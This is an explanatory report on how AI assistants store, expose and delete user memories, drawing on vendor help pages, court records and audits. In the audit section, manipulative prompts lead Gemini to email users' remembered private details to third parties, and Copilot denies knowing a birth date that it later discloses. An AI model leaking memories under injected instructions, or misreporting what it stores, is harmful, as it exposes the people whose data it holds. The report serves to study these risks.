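Users don't appear to mind very much if vendors train on their conversations. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and data practices, and estimated that they would pay $2.97 a month to avoid training, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $11.20 to avoid human review of their conversations. They might pay less in practice. About 60% of those surveyed didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, which also makes it unlikely that many would leave over it.

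Agents give vendors a more practical reason to build memory. Turley wants ChatGPT to notice that someone has landed at an airport and call them a cab without being asked. To do that, it would have to know their travel plans and destination and be able to use their taxi account. Turley told BG2Pod that Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares information for users in advance, is limited because it isn't connected to their lives and can't take action. Any company building agents has this reason to build memory, whether it makes money from subscriptions or ads, and its agents would also need lasting access to users' accounts.

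### Usefulness as the rival explanation

Perhaps vendors build memory simply because it helps people. Disabled users who no longer have to explain their needs in every chat benefit from it, and those who stay with ChatGPT for that reason have chosen the product that works better for them. An economist would still count losing that memory as a switching cost, because a rival would have to learn the same things before it could help as much.

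Vendors could turn memory on by default because it is useful or because it keeps customers, so the default alone doesn't show which motive matters more. Their export policies are better evidence, because a vendor that cared only about lock-in would try to stop users from taking their memories elsewhere, and one that cared only about usefulness would have little reason to. Anthropic's export instructions suggest that usefulness matters more, at least for Anthropic. Google's import tools are less informative, because helping people leave ChatGPT serves Google's interests whichever motive matters more.

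On the available evidence, vendors probably build memory both because it is useful and because it keeps customers. They make a sincere case that it is useful, and OpenAI openly tracks whether people return and credits personalisation with helping to bring them back. There is no good evidence that any vendor designed memory mainly to trap users.

OpenAI's retention measure could still lead it towards lock-in without anyone intending it. Turley treats people coming back after three months as a sign that ChatGPT is solving their problems. But the measure doesn't distinguish people who come back because ChatGPT is helpful from those who come back because switching would take three hours. A team judged on that number has no reason to prefer a memory that makes switching easy.

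## What controls and expiry dates do vendors offer?

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot all let users see and delete at least part of what the assistant remembers about them. None of the four companies documents a way to set an expiry date for a single memory. Users therefore usually have to delete what they want forgotten themselves, and the steps for doing so changed in several products during 2026.

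### Seeing and correcting what an assistant remembers

In November 2026 Google began rolling out a Gemini page called Memory summary. Users could already ask Gemini what it knew about them, but Ellis (2026) found in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that its answers were inconsistent and incomplete. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the new page sorts personal details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and keeps a history of changes. Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Ellis and Keverenge could both open it on free accounts in other countries.

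Users can rewrite the summary themselves or type a request. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer answer a question about how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats.

The table compares the main controls, based on the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and Ellis's account of Gemini. Erasing memory in any of these products does not delete the user's old chats, which the user has to delete separately.

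| Assistant | How users view and correct memory | How they pause it | How they erase all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary or a list of notes, with typed corrections | Turn memory off; saved notes remain | "Delete and turn off memory" |
| Gemini | A summary that they can edit or change by request | Turn Memory off, or turn personalisation off for one chat | No single button; they turn off Memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep Activity |
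| Claude | A list of topics that they can edit, or a request in a chat | "Pause memory", or turn memory off for one chat | "Reset memory", which includes project memories |
| Copilot, personal | A list of saved memories | Turn saved memories off; they remain stored | "Delete all memories" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A list of saved memories, or a request in a chat | Turn saved memories off; they remain stored | Delete the saved memories and turn off the chat history setting |

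OpenAI offers the option "Don't mention this again" next to some details in ChatGPT's summary. Choosing it makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the detail up, but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from. This may be enough for someone who is tired of hearing about a former partner, but not for someone who wants the information gone.

ChatGPT can also show the sources it used to personalise an answer, such as an old chat or a connected email, underneath that answer. The user can open a source, mark it as irrelevant or delete the chat. This is probably more useful than a settings page, because people see the memory when it affects them. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

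Vendors also have a commercial reason to make memory visible. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people thought less of a chatbot with memory when they couldn't see what it remembered, and more of it when they could.

### What happens when a user switches memory off

Turning memory off can mean that the assistant stops using stored memories or that the company deletes them. In its older consumer Copilot app, Microsoft told users that turning off personalisation and memory would make Copilot forget its memories of their conversations. In the version available since August 18, 2026, Copilot stops using the memories but keeps them, and users have to press a separate button to delete them.

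People can now switch memory off for a week without losing anything. But someone used to the old app could turn the setting off and wrongly believe they had erased the assistant's memories.

When users turn off Claude's memory, Anthropic lets them either pause it, which keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which permanently deletes all memories.

Some ChatGPT accounts have one setting for saved memories and another for information drawn from past chats. Turning off the first keeps the existing saved memories, according to OpenAI, but also turns off the second. Turning off the second schedules the information drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days, though the chats themselves remain. Microsoft 365 Copilot treats the two kinds of information the same way, keeping saved memories and deleting details inferred from chats after 30 days.

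Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI treats this as a safety feature, separate from personalisation, and the memory settings don't control it.

Gemini users give up more when they opt out completely. One of the three steps is turning off Keep Activity, the setting that saves a user's chats to their Google account and is on by default for adults. Without it, Gemini can't use Gmail, Google Calendar or the rest of Google Workspace. Turning it back on restores Gemini's access to the apps the user had connected before.

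### How long chats, files and memories last

The next table gives the normal retention periods. Companies can keep some data longer for legal or security reasons, and deleted data takes time to leave their systems.

| Data | Default lifetime | Can the user set a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Saved chats** | | |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | No, but a workspace policy can |
| Gemini | 18 months | Yes: 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
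| Claude | They stay in the user's history, where the user can delete them | Enterprise customers can set a period |
| Copilot, personal | 18 months | Microsoft describes no way to change this |
| **Temporary chats** | | |
| ChatGPT | Up to 30 days | No |
| Gemini | 72 hours | No |
| Claude (incognito) | 30 days | No, but Enterprise customers can lengthen it |
| **Memory entries** | | |
| ChatGPT, saved memories | Until the user deletes them; logs may last another 30 days | No |
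| ChatGPT, details from past chats | No fixed end; ChatGPT revises them | No |
| Gemini, memory summary | No fixed end | No |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, even if the chat has gone | No |
| Copilot, saved memories | Until the user deletes them | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, details from past chats | No fixed end; they go within 7 days once the user deletes every chat that contained them | No |
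| **Files** | | |
| ChatGPT, files saved to the Library | Until the user deletes them | Not on personal accounts; some workplaces set a policy |
| ChatGPT, files in a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose) | Until someone deletes the custom GPT | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, some files outside the Library | 48 hours | A different workplace period may apply |

Of these products, only Gemini's documentation describes a time limit that ordinary users can choose for their saved chats. If the user from the earlier example had mentioned their knee operation to Gemini in March 2026, Google would delete that chat in about September 2027, or by June 2026 with the three-month setting. ChatGPT would keep the chat for as long as the account existed, unless the user deleted it.

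Google keeps some copies beyond this limit. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read a subset of chats, and the company keeps those for up to three years, twice the default period. Google disconnects them from the user's account first, so deleting the account's activity doesn't remove them.

Chats imported from another assistant now go into the same activity record, and users can delete everything from one imported archive at once. The same auto-delete setting presumably applies to these chats, which would partly answer PPC Land's question about how long Google keeps the archives.

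It is less clear whether auto-delete also removes what Gemini has learned from a chat. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. If automatic deletion works the same way, Gemini should stop drawing on a chat when it expires. But Gemini also generates what Google calls "personalised insights" from those chats, and Google doesn't explain whether an entry in the memory summary disappears with the chat that produced it. It says users can add, correct and delete information in the summary themselves.

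Anyone who relies on the three-month setting should therefore also check the summary and any instructions they have asked Gemini to save. Those instructions remain until the user deletes them.

### Expiry and revision

ChatGPT keeps saved memories until someone removes them. A user could tell it to remember something only until Friday, but nothing in OpenAI's instructions suggests that it would delete the entry then. The help pages for Gemini, Claude and Copilot don't describe an expiry date for individual memories either.

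Programming tools have gone further with expiry dates. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's Copilot chat products, kept stored facts about a codebase for up to 28 days when GitHub released the feature in preview in early 2026. Such a limit makes sense for code because a note about a function's location becomes wrong when somebody moves the function, and the tool can find the new location by rereading the code. An assistant that loses its record of a user's nut allergy can't look it up again that way, but this doesn't rule out letting users set a time limit for a particular fact.

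Some consumer products revise memories instead of letting them expire. For example, ChatGPT can change a memory of a planned trip to Singapore into a memory of a past one. If the memory had expired when the trip ended, no record of the trip would remain. Revision is better for a user who wants advice on where to go next, but a user who mentioned the trip only to get a packing list would be better served by expiry.

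Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot may discard older details from past chats as it learns what is most helpful to retain, and that it merges related saved memories and updates outdated ones. But people may want the assistant to forget details that are still helpful to it. A diagnosis may remain relevant to meal plans, travel and exercise for years, so a system that keeps whatever is helpful is likely to keep it. Users also can't know in advance when the assistant will drop a detail.

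Google already uses an expiry rule elsewhere in Gemini. People can record their face and voice to create an avatar, and Google automatically deletes the recordings if they go unused for three years. A similar rule could delete memories that haven't affected any answers for a long time.

### Claude's memories now outlast their chats

Anthropic's change to Claude in 2026 weakened one of the easiest ways to make an assistant forget. Anthropic describes how deletion works in the older version, which some business customers still have:

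1. The user deletes a conversation, or it expires under the company's retention policy.
2. The summary of that conversation goes with it.
3. Within 24 hours, Claude updates its overall account of the user to leave out what came from the deleted conversation.

Users could remove what Claude had inferred from a conversation by deleting the conversation, without needing to know what those inferences were. For example, deleting a chat about a dispute with a manager would also delete any conclusions Claude had drawn from it, unless the same information appeared in another chat.

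In the current version, deleting a conversation does not delete the topics Claude has saved from it. To remove what Claude saved about the dispute, the user has to delete or edit the relevant topic in the memory settings, or tell Claude in a chat to forget it. Users who don't realise Claude saved anything won't know to do either.

The new design has good points. People can delete old conversations without erasing Claude's memory of their job or their manager's name, and they can remove a mistaken memory but keep the conversation. Anthropic doesn't explain why it removed the link. The change may just result from saving facts immediately instead of rebuilding a summary every day.

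Claude has moved closer to how ChatGPT worked from the beginning. In 2024, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that deleting a chat would not erase them. Microsoft 365 Copilot combines the two approaches. Its saved memories survive the deletion of a chat, but if a user deletes every chat in which a piece of information appeared, Microsoft says all traces of it disappear within seven days from the details Copilot inferred from chats.

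An assistant could give every user both options by asking, when they delete a chat, whether to also delete the memories that came from it. The product would need to record which chat each memory came from. ChatGPT already does something like this when it lists the sources of an answer.

### Temporary chats can now draw on memory

When OpenAI introduced memory, it presented temporary chat as a way to talk to ChatGPT without using memory. Temporary chats also wouldn't appear in the user's history or train the company's models. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that users have been able to let temporary chats use memory since August 27, 2026.

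The user chooses between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat before sending the first message and can't switch afterwards. A personalised chat can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an unpersonalised one uses none of them and works much as temporary chats did before. Neither creates or updates memories while it remains temporary.

The personalised mode lets ChatGPT read from memory without writing to it. For example, someone who is thinking about leaving their job might want ChatGPT to consider what it knows about their family and finances, but not to remember that they asked. Previously they had to type out the background in a temporary chat or have the conversation in an ordinary one.

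The second change lets users save a temporary chat after it has begun. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, saving turns it into a regular chat, which then follows the account's usual settings. ChatGPT may use the chat to personalise later answers if memory is on, and OpenAI may train on it if the user allows training on their chats. Its files may also move into the user's Library.

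Saving a chat makes the whole conversation available to memory. A person might spend half an hour describing a problem in confidence, then save the chat only because it ends with a useful draft letter. Copying the letter into a document instead would keep the rest of the conversation out of memory.

In August, temporary chats started unpersonalised unless the user chose otherwise, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's more recent instructions leave the default unclear. In them, OpenAI tells users they can turn personalisation off before they begin, which implies that it starts on, but also describes a mobile app menu labelled "Unpersonalized". Users who want a chat without memory may therefore need to check the setting each time.

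Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, is stricter. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, it doesn't use existing memories, and the user can't save it as a regular chat or reopen it after closing it. Claude can still see preferences the user has written in their profile. In the newest version of the product, Claude can't create files or run code in incognito chats.

Anthropic also lets people who want to keep a conversation turn memory off for that chat before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses its memories nor adds to them. The chat stays in the user's history, where Claude can still find it when searching old conversations, so a fact from it could reach a later chat even though Claude never saved it as a memory.

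ChatGPT has a similar halfway option called a locked chat. It can use existing memories, but new messages in it don't affect other chats. If the user unlocks it permanently, ChatGPT may use the full conversation for memory.

Google keeps temporary chats for the shortest time, 72 hours, partly so that they are available after a system failure. Gemini can refer back to the last 24 hours of the conversation. OpenAI says it keeps its copies longer for safety. If a temporary chat in ChatGPT uses a custom GPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data even longer.

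### Retention settings at work

Employers often need to delete records on a schedule. Some assistants let them do this for chats, but it is harder for memory.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator can set a policy that deletes chats after three months, but Microsoft says that such policies don't apply to memories and that administrators can't set how long memories last. Administrators also can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers. An employee's saved memory about a confidential project could therefore remain long after the company has deleted the chat it came from.

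Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder in each employee's mailbox. The employer's administrators can search for and export them with the tools they use for legal investigations. Administrators can also delete memories, but only through a technical interface. Copilot doesn't log changes to memory, so a company may not be able to tell when an employee added or removed something.

Turning memory off for a whole organisation deletes saved memories in some products but not in others. If an administrator turns it off in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot stops using saved memories but keeps them. If an owner turns it off in Claude, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories. Deletion is better for a company that wants the data gone, but an owner who only wanted to pause the feature would erase months of other members' saved memories.

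Claude's business version has the same mismatch between chats and memories. Anthropic says owners can't view or edit an individual's memories, but it includes memory entries in the data that administrators can export, so employers may still be able to read them.

Temporary chats are also less private at work. Microsoft 365 Copilot administrators can find them just as they can ordinary chats. Owners of Claude business accounts can export incognito chats. Eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers can access temporary chats through OpenAI's compliance tools for 30 days, even if they have set a different retention period.

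On Google's work and school accounts, administrators control how long Gemini keeps activity, and Google warns that users may not be able to see that period. University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* reports that these features did not reach the university's accounts until June 2026, ten months after Google announced temporary chats for consumers. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's separate assistant for businesses, memory is on by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, and administrators can turn it off for everyone.

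### Keeping sensitive facts out

Some recent changes limit what assistants remember. Claude, for example, saves sensitive details only if the user opts in. The first time it declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice offering to turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive detail. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

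Claude never saves, even on request, some kinds of information, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Google says that when Gemini's memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise answers. Google suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want Gemini to remember.

That advice works only if people know before a conversation begins that it will be sensitive. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, some people said they had told an assistant more than they intended while they were distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated. Others realised only later that it had kept what they said. Some had deleted information repeatedly and still doubted that it was gone.

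A fixed list of sensitive subjects also misses some sensitive facts. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. Both facts concern their career, but only the second could get them into trouble. Xu and colleagues' 15 categories therefore include career-sensitive information, negative self-image and tensions with friends or colleagues, as well as health and finances.

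Xu and colleagues built these categories into a prototype called FENCE, which decides what may enter memory before the assistant stores it. It works as follows:

1. During setup, the user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect. All of them start switched on.
2. As the user chats, a language model checks each message for information in those categories.
3. If it finds any, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory. The assistant can still use the information to answer the current question.
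4. FENCE deletes the conversation after 24 hours, unless the user has chosen three days or a week.
5. The user can override this for a particular conversation, either by keeping the chat but leaving it out of memory, or by treating it as an ordinary chat.

For example, if someone describes a recent breakup and asks whether they should see a doctor, FENCE detects emotional vulnerability, a romantic relationship and health, and starts the countdown automatically. It has two features that the main assistants lack: users can set a rule in advance for categories they choose, and the conversations covered by that rule have an expiry date.

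Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with only the usual controls for inspecting and deleting memories. Each worked through the same scenario in both, in varying order. They rated FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what it would remember and why. They liked making the decision once instead of managing each disclosure separately.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short for participants to notice what the assistant no longer remembers. All the participants had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were more likely than most people to value the feature. With every category protected, FENCE would exclude conversations about family, work and health, where memory often helps most. Because it excludes whole conversations, it would also lose any harmless preferences mentioned in them.

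Withholding health information by default could mean that the disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed have to explain their needs again in every chat. They could turn that category off in FENCE or opt in to sensitive topics in Claude, but only if they knew the setting existed. Claude users are more likely to know, because Claude notifies them when it declines to save something.

FENCE also can't control what the model provider keeps. The prototype deletes conversations from its own database, but it sends them to Google's Gemini to generate replies. Xu and colleagues left the provider's storage outside the scope of their design, so Google could still have a copy of a conversation that FENCE has deleted.

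## Does deleting a memory remove it?

People who follow a vendor's steps for deleting memories usually have to trust that the steps worked. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested those steps on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They told each assistant personal details, deleted everything, and then tried to get the details back. All five assistants still disclosed some of them, in from 2% of answers for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT. But the checks began just 48 hours after the deletion, so it is hard to tell whether the deletions had failed or were still in progress.

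### How the audit worked

Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, including a favourite food, a passport number, a surgery date and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult, so that a correct answer would probably come from the account's memory rather than the model's general knowledge.

They gave the details to free accounts in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented person mentioned them while getting help with something else, such as an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the person pasted in a document that contained phrases like "remember this" and asked for a summary or a rewrite. Most of the assistants stored more details from pasted text. Copilot, for example, stored 65% of them, compared with 40% from ordinary chats.

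The researchers then tested each assistant's recall in three conditions:

1. They left all memory on and deleted nothing.
2. They deleted the chats but kept persistent memory, meaning whatever the assistant stores separately from the chats.
3. They deleted both and waited 48 hours.

In each condition, the researchers asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, then asked for each detail by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail, a half-finished sentence, or an invented emergency. They repeated everything three times, for a total of about 3,800 sessions. A language model judged whether each answer contained the planted detail, and it agreed with human judges on 99% of a sample of 500 answers.

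The researchers had wanted to test more products, but they excluded Grok because of its bot detection and Mistral because of its message limit. They also dropped Meta AI and Perplexity, which they report had removed their long-term memory features during the study.

### What users can see

The next table shows the share of the 83 details that came to light in each of three ways after the researchers deleted the ordinary chats but not the persistent memory. The last column is calculated from the gaps they report.

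| Assistant | In the memory list users can open | When asked "What do you remember about me?" | When asked for each detail by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

On average, the lists showed 21% of the details, while direct questions brought out 42%. The gap was larger with pasted text, at about 26 percentage points. Users can't delete a note they don't know about, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that they rarely asked for notes to be made.

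The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude's list contained as many details as Claude could recall, so a user who checked the settings page would have got a fairly accurate picture of what it remembered. Asking Claude directly would have given a much less accurate one. Gemini's list showed nothing, so everything Gemini recalled counted towards the gap. Gemini has since gained its memory summary page and Copilot has a new version, so both gaps may be smaller now.

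For the direct questions, the researchers also apparently counted a detail as stored if the assistant revealed it even once. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the details at some point, but only 35% of its answers to direct questions contained the detail requested. A user who asks once and is told that ChatGPT doesn't know can't safely conclude that the information is gone. Copilot denied knowing one invented person's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to an indirect prompt.

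The gap doesn't prove that vendors keep a secret second memory. The researchers had just deleted the chats, so the assistants may have recalled some details from chats that were not yet fully erased. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's summary omits some details, such as less relevant ones, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find them.

### What survived a full deletion

The table below shows how often the assistants answered direct questions correctly before and after the researchers deleted persistent memory. The last column averages the results for direct and indirect prompts across both ways of planting the details. Replika's "before" figures are approximate because they are calculated from the averages for all five assistants.

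| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before and after | Pasted text, before and after | Overall leakage after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0%, then 26.7% | 45.5%, then 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | About 26%, then 13.4% | About 21%, then 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8%, then 23.8% | 33.3%, then 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3%, then 0.0% | 21.4%, then 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1%, then 0.6% | 19.4%, then 5.0% | 2.1% |

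Deletion worked well for Claude and fairly well for Gemini. After ordinary chats, it reduced ChatGPT's correct answers by only about a quarter. ChatGPT still disclosed that an invented person had ulcerative colitis, had been approved for a work visa, or was estranged from their parents. Replika disclosed medical conditions and self-harm.

Copilot's results are the strangest, because deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text, even though the invented people and the product were the same. Copilot's overall figure of 10.4% therefore describes neither case. One of the deletions may not have gone through when the researchers checked.

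The main problem with testing only two people is that all the results depend on a handful of accounts. Each was asked about 83 details three times, which produced hundreds of answers, but if deletion failed on one account, many of those answers would reveal deleted information at once. The audit shows that information can survive a user's attempt to delete it, but it can't establish how often this happens to real users.

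### Slow deletion or failed deletion?

Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours because vendors acknowledge that deletion can take time, but this may not have been long enough. OpenAI gives no exact time for changes to memory to take effect, and some of its deletions can take up to 30 days. A second check after a month would have shown whether the remaining details had disappeared by then.

Gemini's results fit a slow or incomplete cleanup better than a permanent hidden copy. The button for deleting all of its memories wasn't available, so the researchers could only delete its chat activity again, as they had in the second condition. Yet the rate of correct answers to direct questions fell from 10.3% to zero after ordinary chats. This may be because more time had passed, or because the second deletion would also have removed the chats from the earlier checks, in which Gemini had repeated some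 of the details.

A delay in deletion still matters because most people who delete a memory probably expect the assistant to stop using it immediately, even if the company needs another month to erase it from its servers. Someone who shares an account with a partner might delete a conversation because the partner will use ChatGPT that evening.

During the test, OpenAI was also starting to replace ChatGPT's saved notes with a new synthesised profile. The researchers cleared the list of saved memories, but this might not have cleared the profile if their free accounts had moved to the new system partway through. ChatGPT's current "Delete and turn off memory" button could produce a different result.

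### Could the assistants have been guessing?

Some of the 83 details are easy to guess. An assistant that names the United States as someone's country, or English as their language, will often be right without remembering anything. Putting the same questions to an account that never received the details would help show which answers were guesses, but the audit reports no such comparison. Ramesh made this kind of comparison in the Gemma experiment.

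Guessing could explain part of the pattern. After deletion, life events and locations leaked most often in the ordinary-chat tests, and identifiers such as passport numbers leaked much less. A location is easier to guess than a passport number. But the assistants had also stored fewer identifiers and refused to reveal them more often, which could also explain the difference.

The lowest rates in the table suggest that blind guesses were not often correct. Gemini answered none of the direct questions correctly after ordinary chats, while Claude got 0.6% and Copilot got 1.9% after pasted text. ChatGPT may be more willing to guess than the other three, but it is unlikely to have named ulcerative colitis by chance. Guessing probably accounts for some of ChatGPT's 17.8%, but not most of it.

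Replika's result is harder to assess, because the paper describes how the researchers deleted memories from the other four assistants but not from Replika. None of the five companies appears to have replied publicly to the findings, and no other team seems to have repeated the deletion test on the same products.

### How a deleted fact can come back

Laboratory studies suggest that even a careful deletion could fail if related items remain. *MemLeak* (2026) tested a memory system that stores both text and images, and found that deleted facts leaked through such items at a rate of 48.7%. The rate fell to 12.0% when the researchers tracked which items came from each fact so that they could delete those too.

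Most of the remaining leakage came from images that nobody had linked to the deleted fact. For example, a user might delete the note that they have a dog but keep a holiday photograph with the dog in it. When a second model searched the remaining images for clues, leakage fell to 2.0%, or 6 of 300 cases. But it also flagged 21% of the retained images for removal, and users might not be happy to lose that many pictures to delete a few facts.

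*MemLeak* didn't test a commercial assistant, so its percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. But those products also store files and build new notes from old conversations. A vendor that doesn't record where each note came from will struggle to remove everything that depends on a deleted chat.

Deleted chats can also survive when the model runs on the user's own device. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running locally on Android phones. In one experiment, the tool recovered 26 facts, while the original session could reach only 14. An investigator needs forensic access to the phone's data to use the tool, and the result doesn't show that the same method would work on a cloud service such as ChatGPT.

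### When Gemini put memories into emails

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an assistant would pass remembered details to someone else. They connected Gemini to email and gave it prompts designed to make it send a message. They counted a leak only if the email arrived and contained a planted detail that hadn't come up in the current conversation, so memory was the only likely source.

Gemini disclosed the tested detail 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 details reached the recipient at least once. These included a home address, a mother's maiden name, immigration status, and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked less often, about 10% of the time.

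All of Gemini's memory was on for this test, so it didn't measure the effect of deleting a memory. The prompts were also manipulative, and Gemini would probably leak much less when given ordinary requests to write an email. The researchers reasoned that an attacker could hide similar instructions in text that a user pastes into the chat. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants wouldn't send the emails by themselves.

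The test does show why the timing of a deletion matters, since deleting a memory can't recall an email that Gemini has already sent.

### What vendors keep on purpose

Some information remains after a user deletes it because the vendor has chosen to keep it. OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for 30 days and says they are for safety and debugging. Deleted chats can also stay on its systems for 30 days, although OpenAI says neither the user nor its support staff can restore them.

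These delays have ordinary explanations. A company needs time to clear copies from many servers, and an engineer investigating a memory bug may need to know what the assistant stored last week. A log that engineers can read for a month is also much less of a concern for most users than a note that ChatGPT can bring up in conversation.

OpenAI's exception for rare, high-risk situations is different because it covers what ChatGPT may use as well as what the company stores. It applies even when memory is off and, according to OpenAI, in temporary chats. Its help page doesn't define these situations, but a plausible case is a user who describes a plan to hurt themselves and then, in a new chat, asks a question that seems harmless. Without information from the first chat, the assistant could miss the danger.

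There is a good argument for this exception because it could save a life, but it also means that no setting makes ChatGPT forget completely. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't give a time limit for this context or explain whether deleting the original chat removes it. The exception probably doesn't explain what Jarin and colleagues found, because ChatGPT also disclosed harmless details after deletion, such as moving in with a partner.

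### The court order to keep deleted chats

The 2025 order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats came from a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and other news organisations. They argued that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and that its conversation logs would prove it.

The magistrate judge in the case, Ona Wang, had refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve every log. She also asked whether the company could set aside the chats of users who had requested deletion, perhaps in anonymous form, and felt that she never got an answer. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". From then on, the order covered data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted at a user's request or because a privacy law required it.

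OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later, and she refused the next day. She was concerned that deleted chats might differ from the ones OpenAI kept. She imagined someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete those chats. If enough people did this, a sample of the remaining chats would understate how often people used ChatGPT to avoid the paywall.

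In its formal objection of June 3, OpenAI (2025) replied that the news organisations had no evidence that anyone behaved this way. It said that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations they could sample, and that complying with the order as written would take months of engineering work. It also said the order affected the consumer version of ChatGPT (Free, Plus and Pro) and the API, which other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Its public statement also listed the Team plan. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were API customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing.

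At a hearing on May 27, Wang tried to reassure users by repeating that their data wouldn't become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI objected to the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place on June 26, as MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he did so because he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users infringing copyright would want to delete their chats for that reason.

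The duty to preserve newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended it as of September 26. The two sides had agreed on the terms, which treat three groups of users differently:

| Whose chats | What happened after September 26, 2025 |
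|---|---|
| Most users | OpenAI could delete new data normally but had to keep what it had already set aside |
| Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | OpenAI no longer had to keep even the data it had already set aside |
| Accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the user was | OpenAI had to go on preserving their data |

The news organisations chose the listed domains, which belong mostly to news and content sites. For everyone else, whether OpenAI had to keep a deleted chat depended on when and where the chat took place. If someone in Chicago deleted a chat about their health in June 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have purged it by the end of July. Under the agreement, the company had to keep that chat with no fixed end date, but it no longer had to keep the same chat from someone in Paris.

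OpenAI says the stored data runs from April to September 2025, although the order began in May, probably because some chats deleted in April were still waiting to be removed when the order arrived. The company's 30-day delay in removing deleted chats normally makes little difference to users, but here it would have extended the order to chats that users had deleted before it was issued.

In a later, separate ruling on January 5, 2026, the court upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Those logs came from the conversations OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, not from the deleted chats it had set aside. Users whose deletions had gone through before then were better protected from that demand than users who had kept their chats.

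In July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and other outlets asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says the company is accused of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the outlets' content. If the court agrees about the logs, it could penalize OpenAI for deleting conversations, even though users complain that the company keeps them too long.

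## What pushes vendors towards forgetting?

Privacy law, customers in regulated fields, computing costs, and competition from assistants that promise to store less all push vendors away from permanent memory. Between 2024 and 2026, these pressures delayed some launches, probably led OpenAI to add a consent prompt in Europe, and left memory unavailable to some healthcare and public-sector customers. Despite them, memories in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot still do not expire by default.

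### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Loomba and Leong point out that the law may treat an assistant's stored memories like an ordinary customer database, so a vendor can't easily argue that it is unable to find or correct a particular memory.

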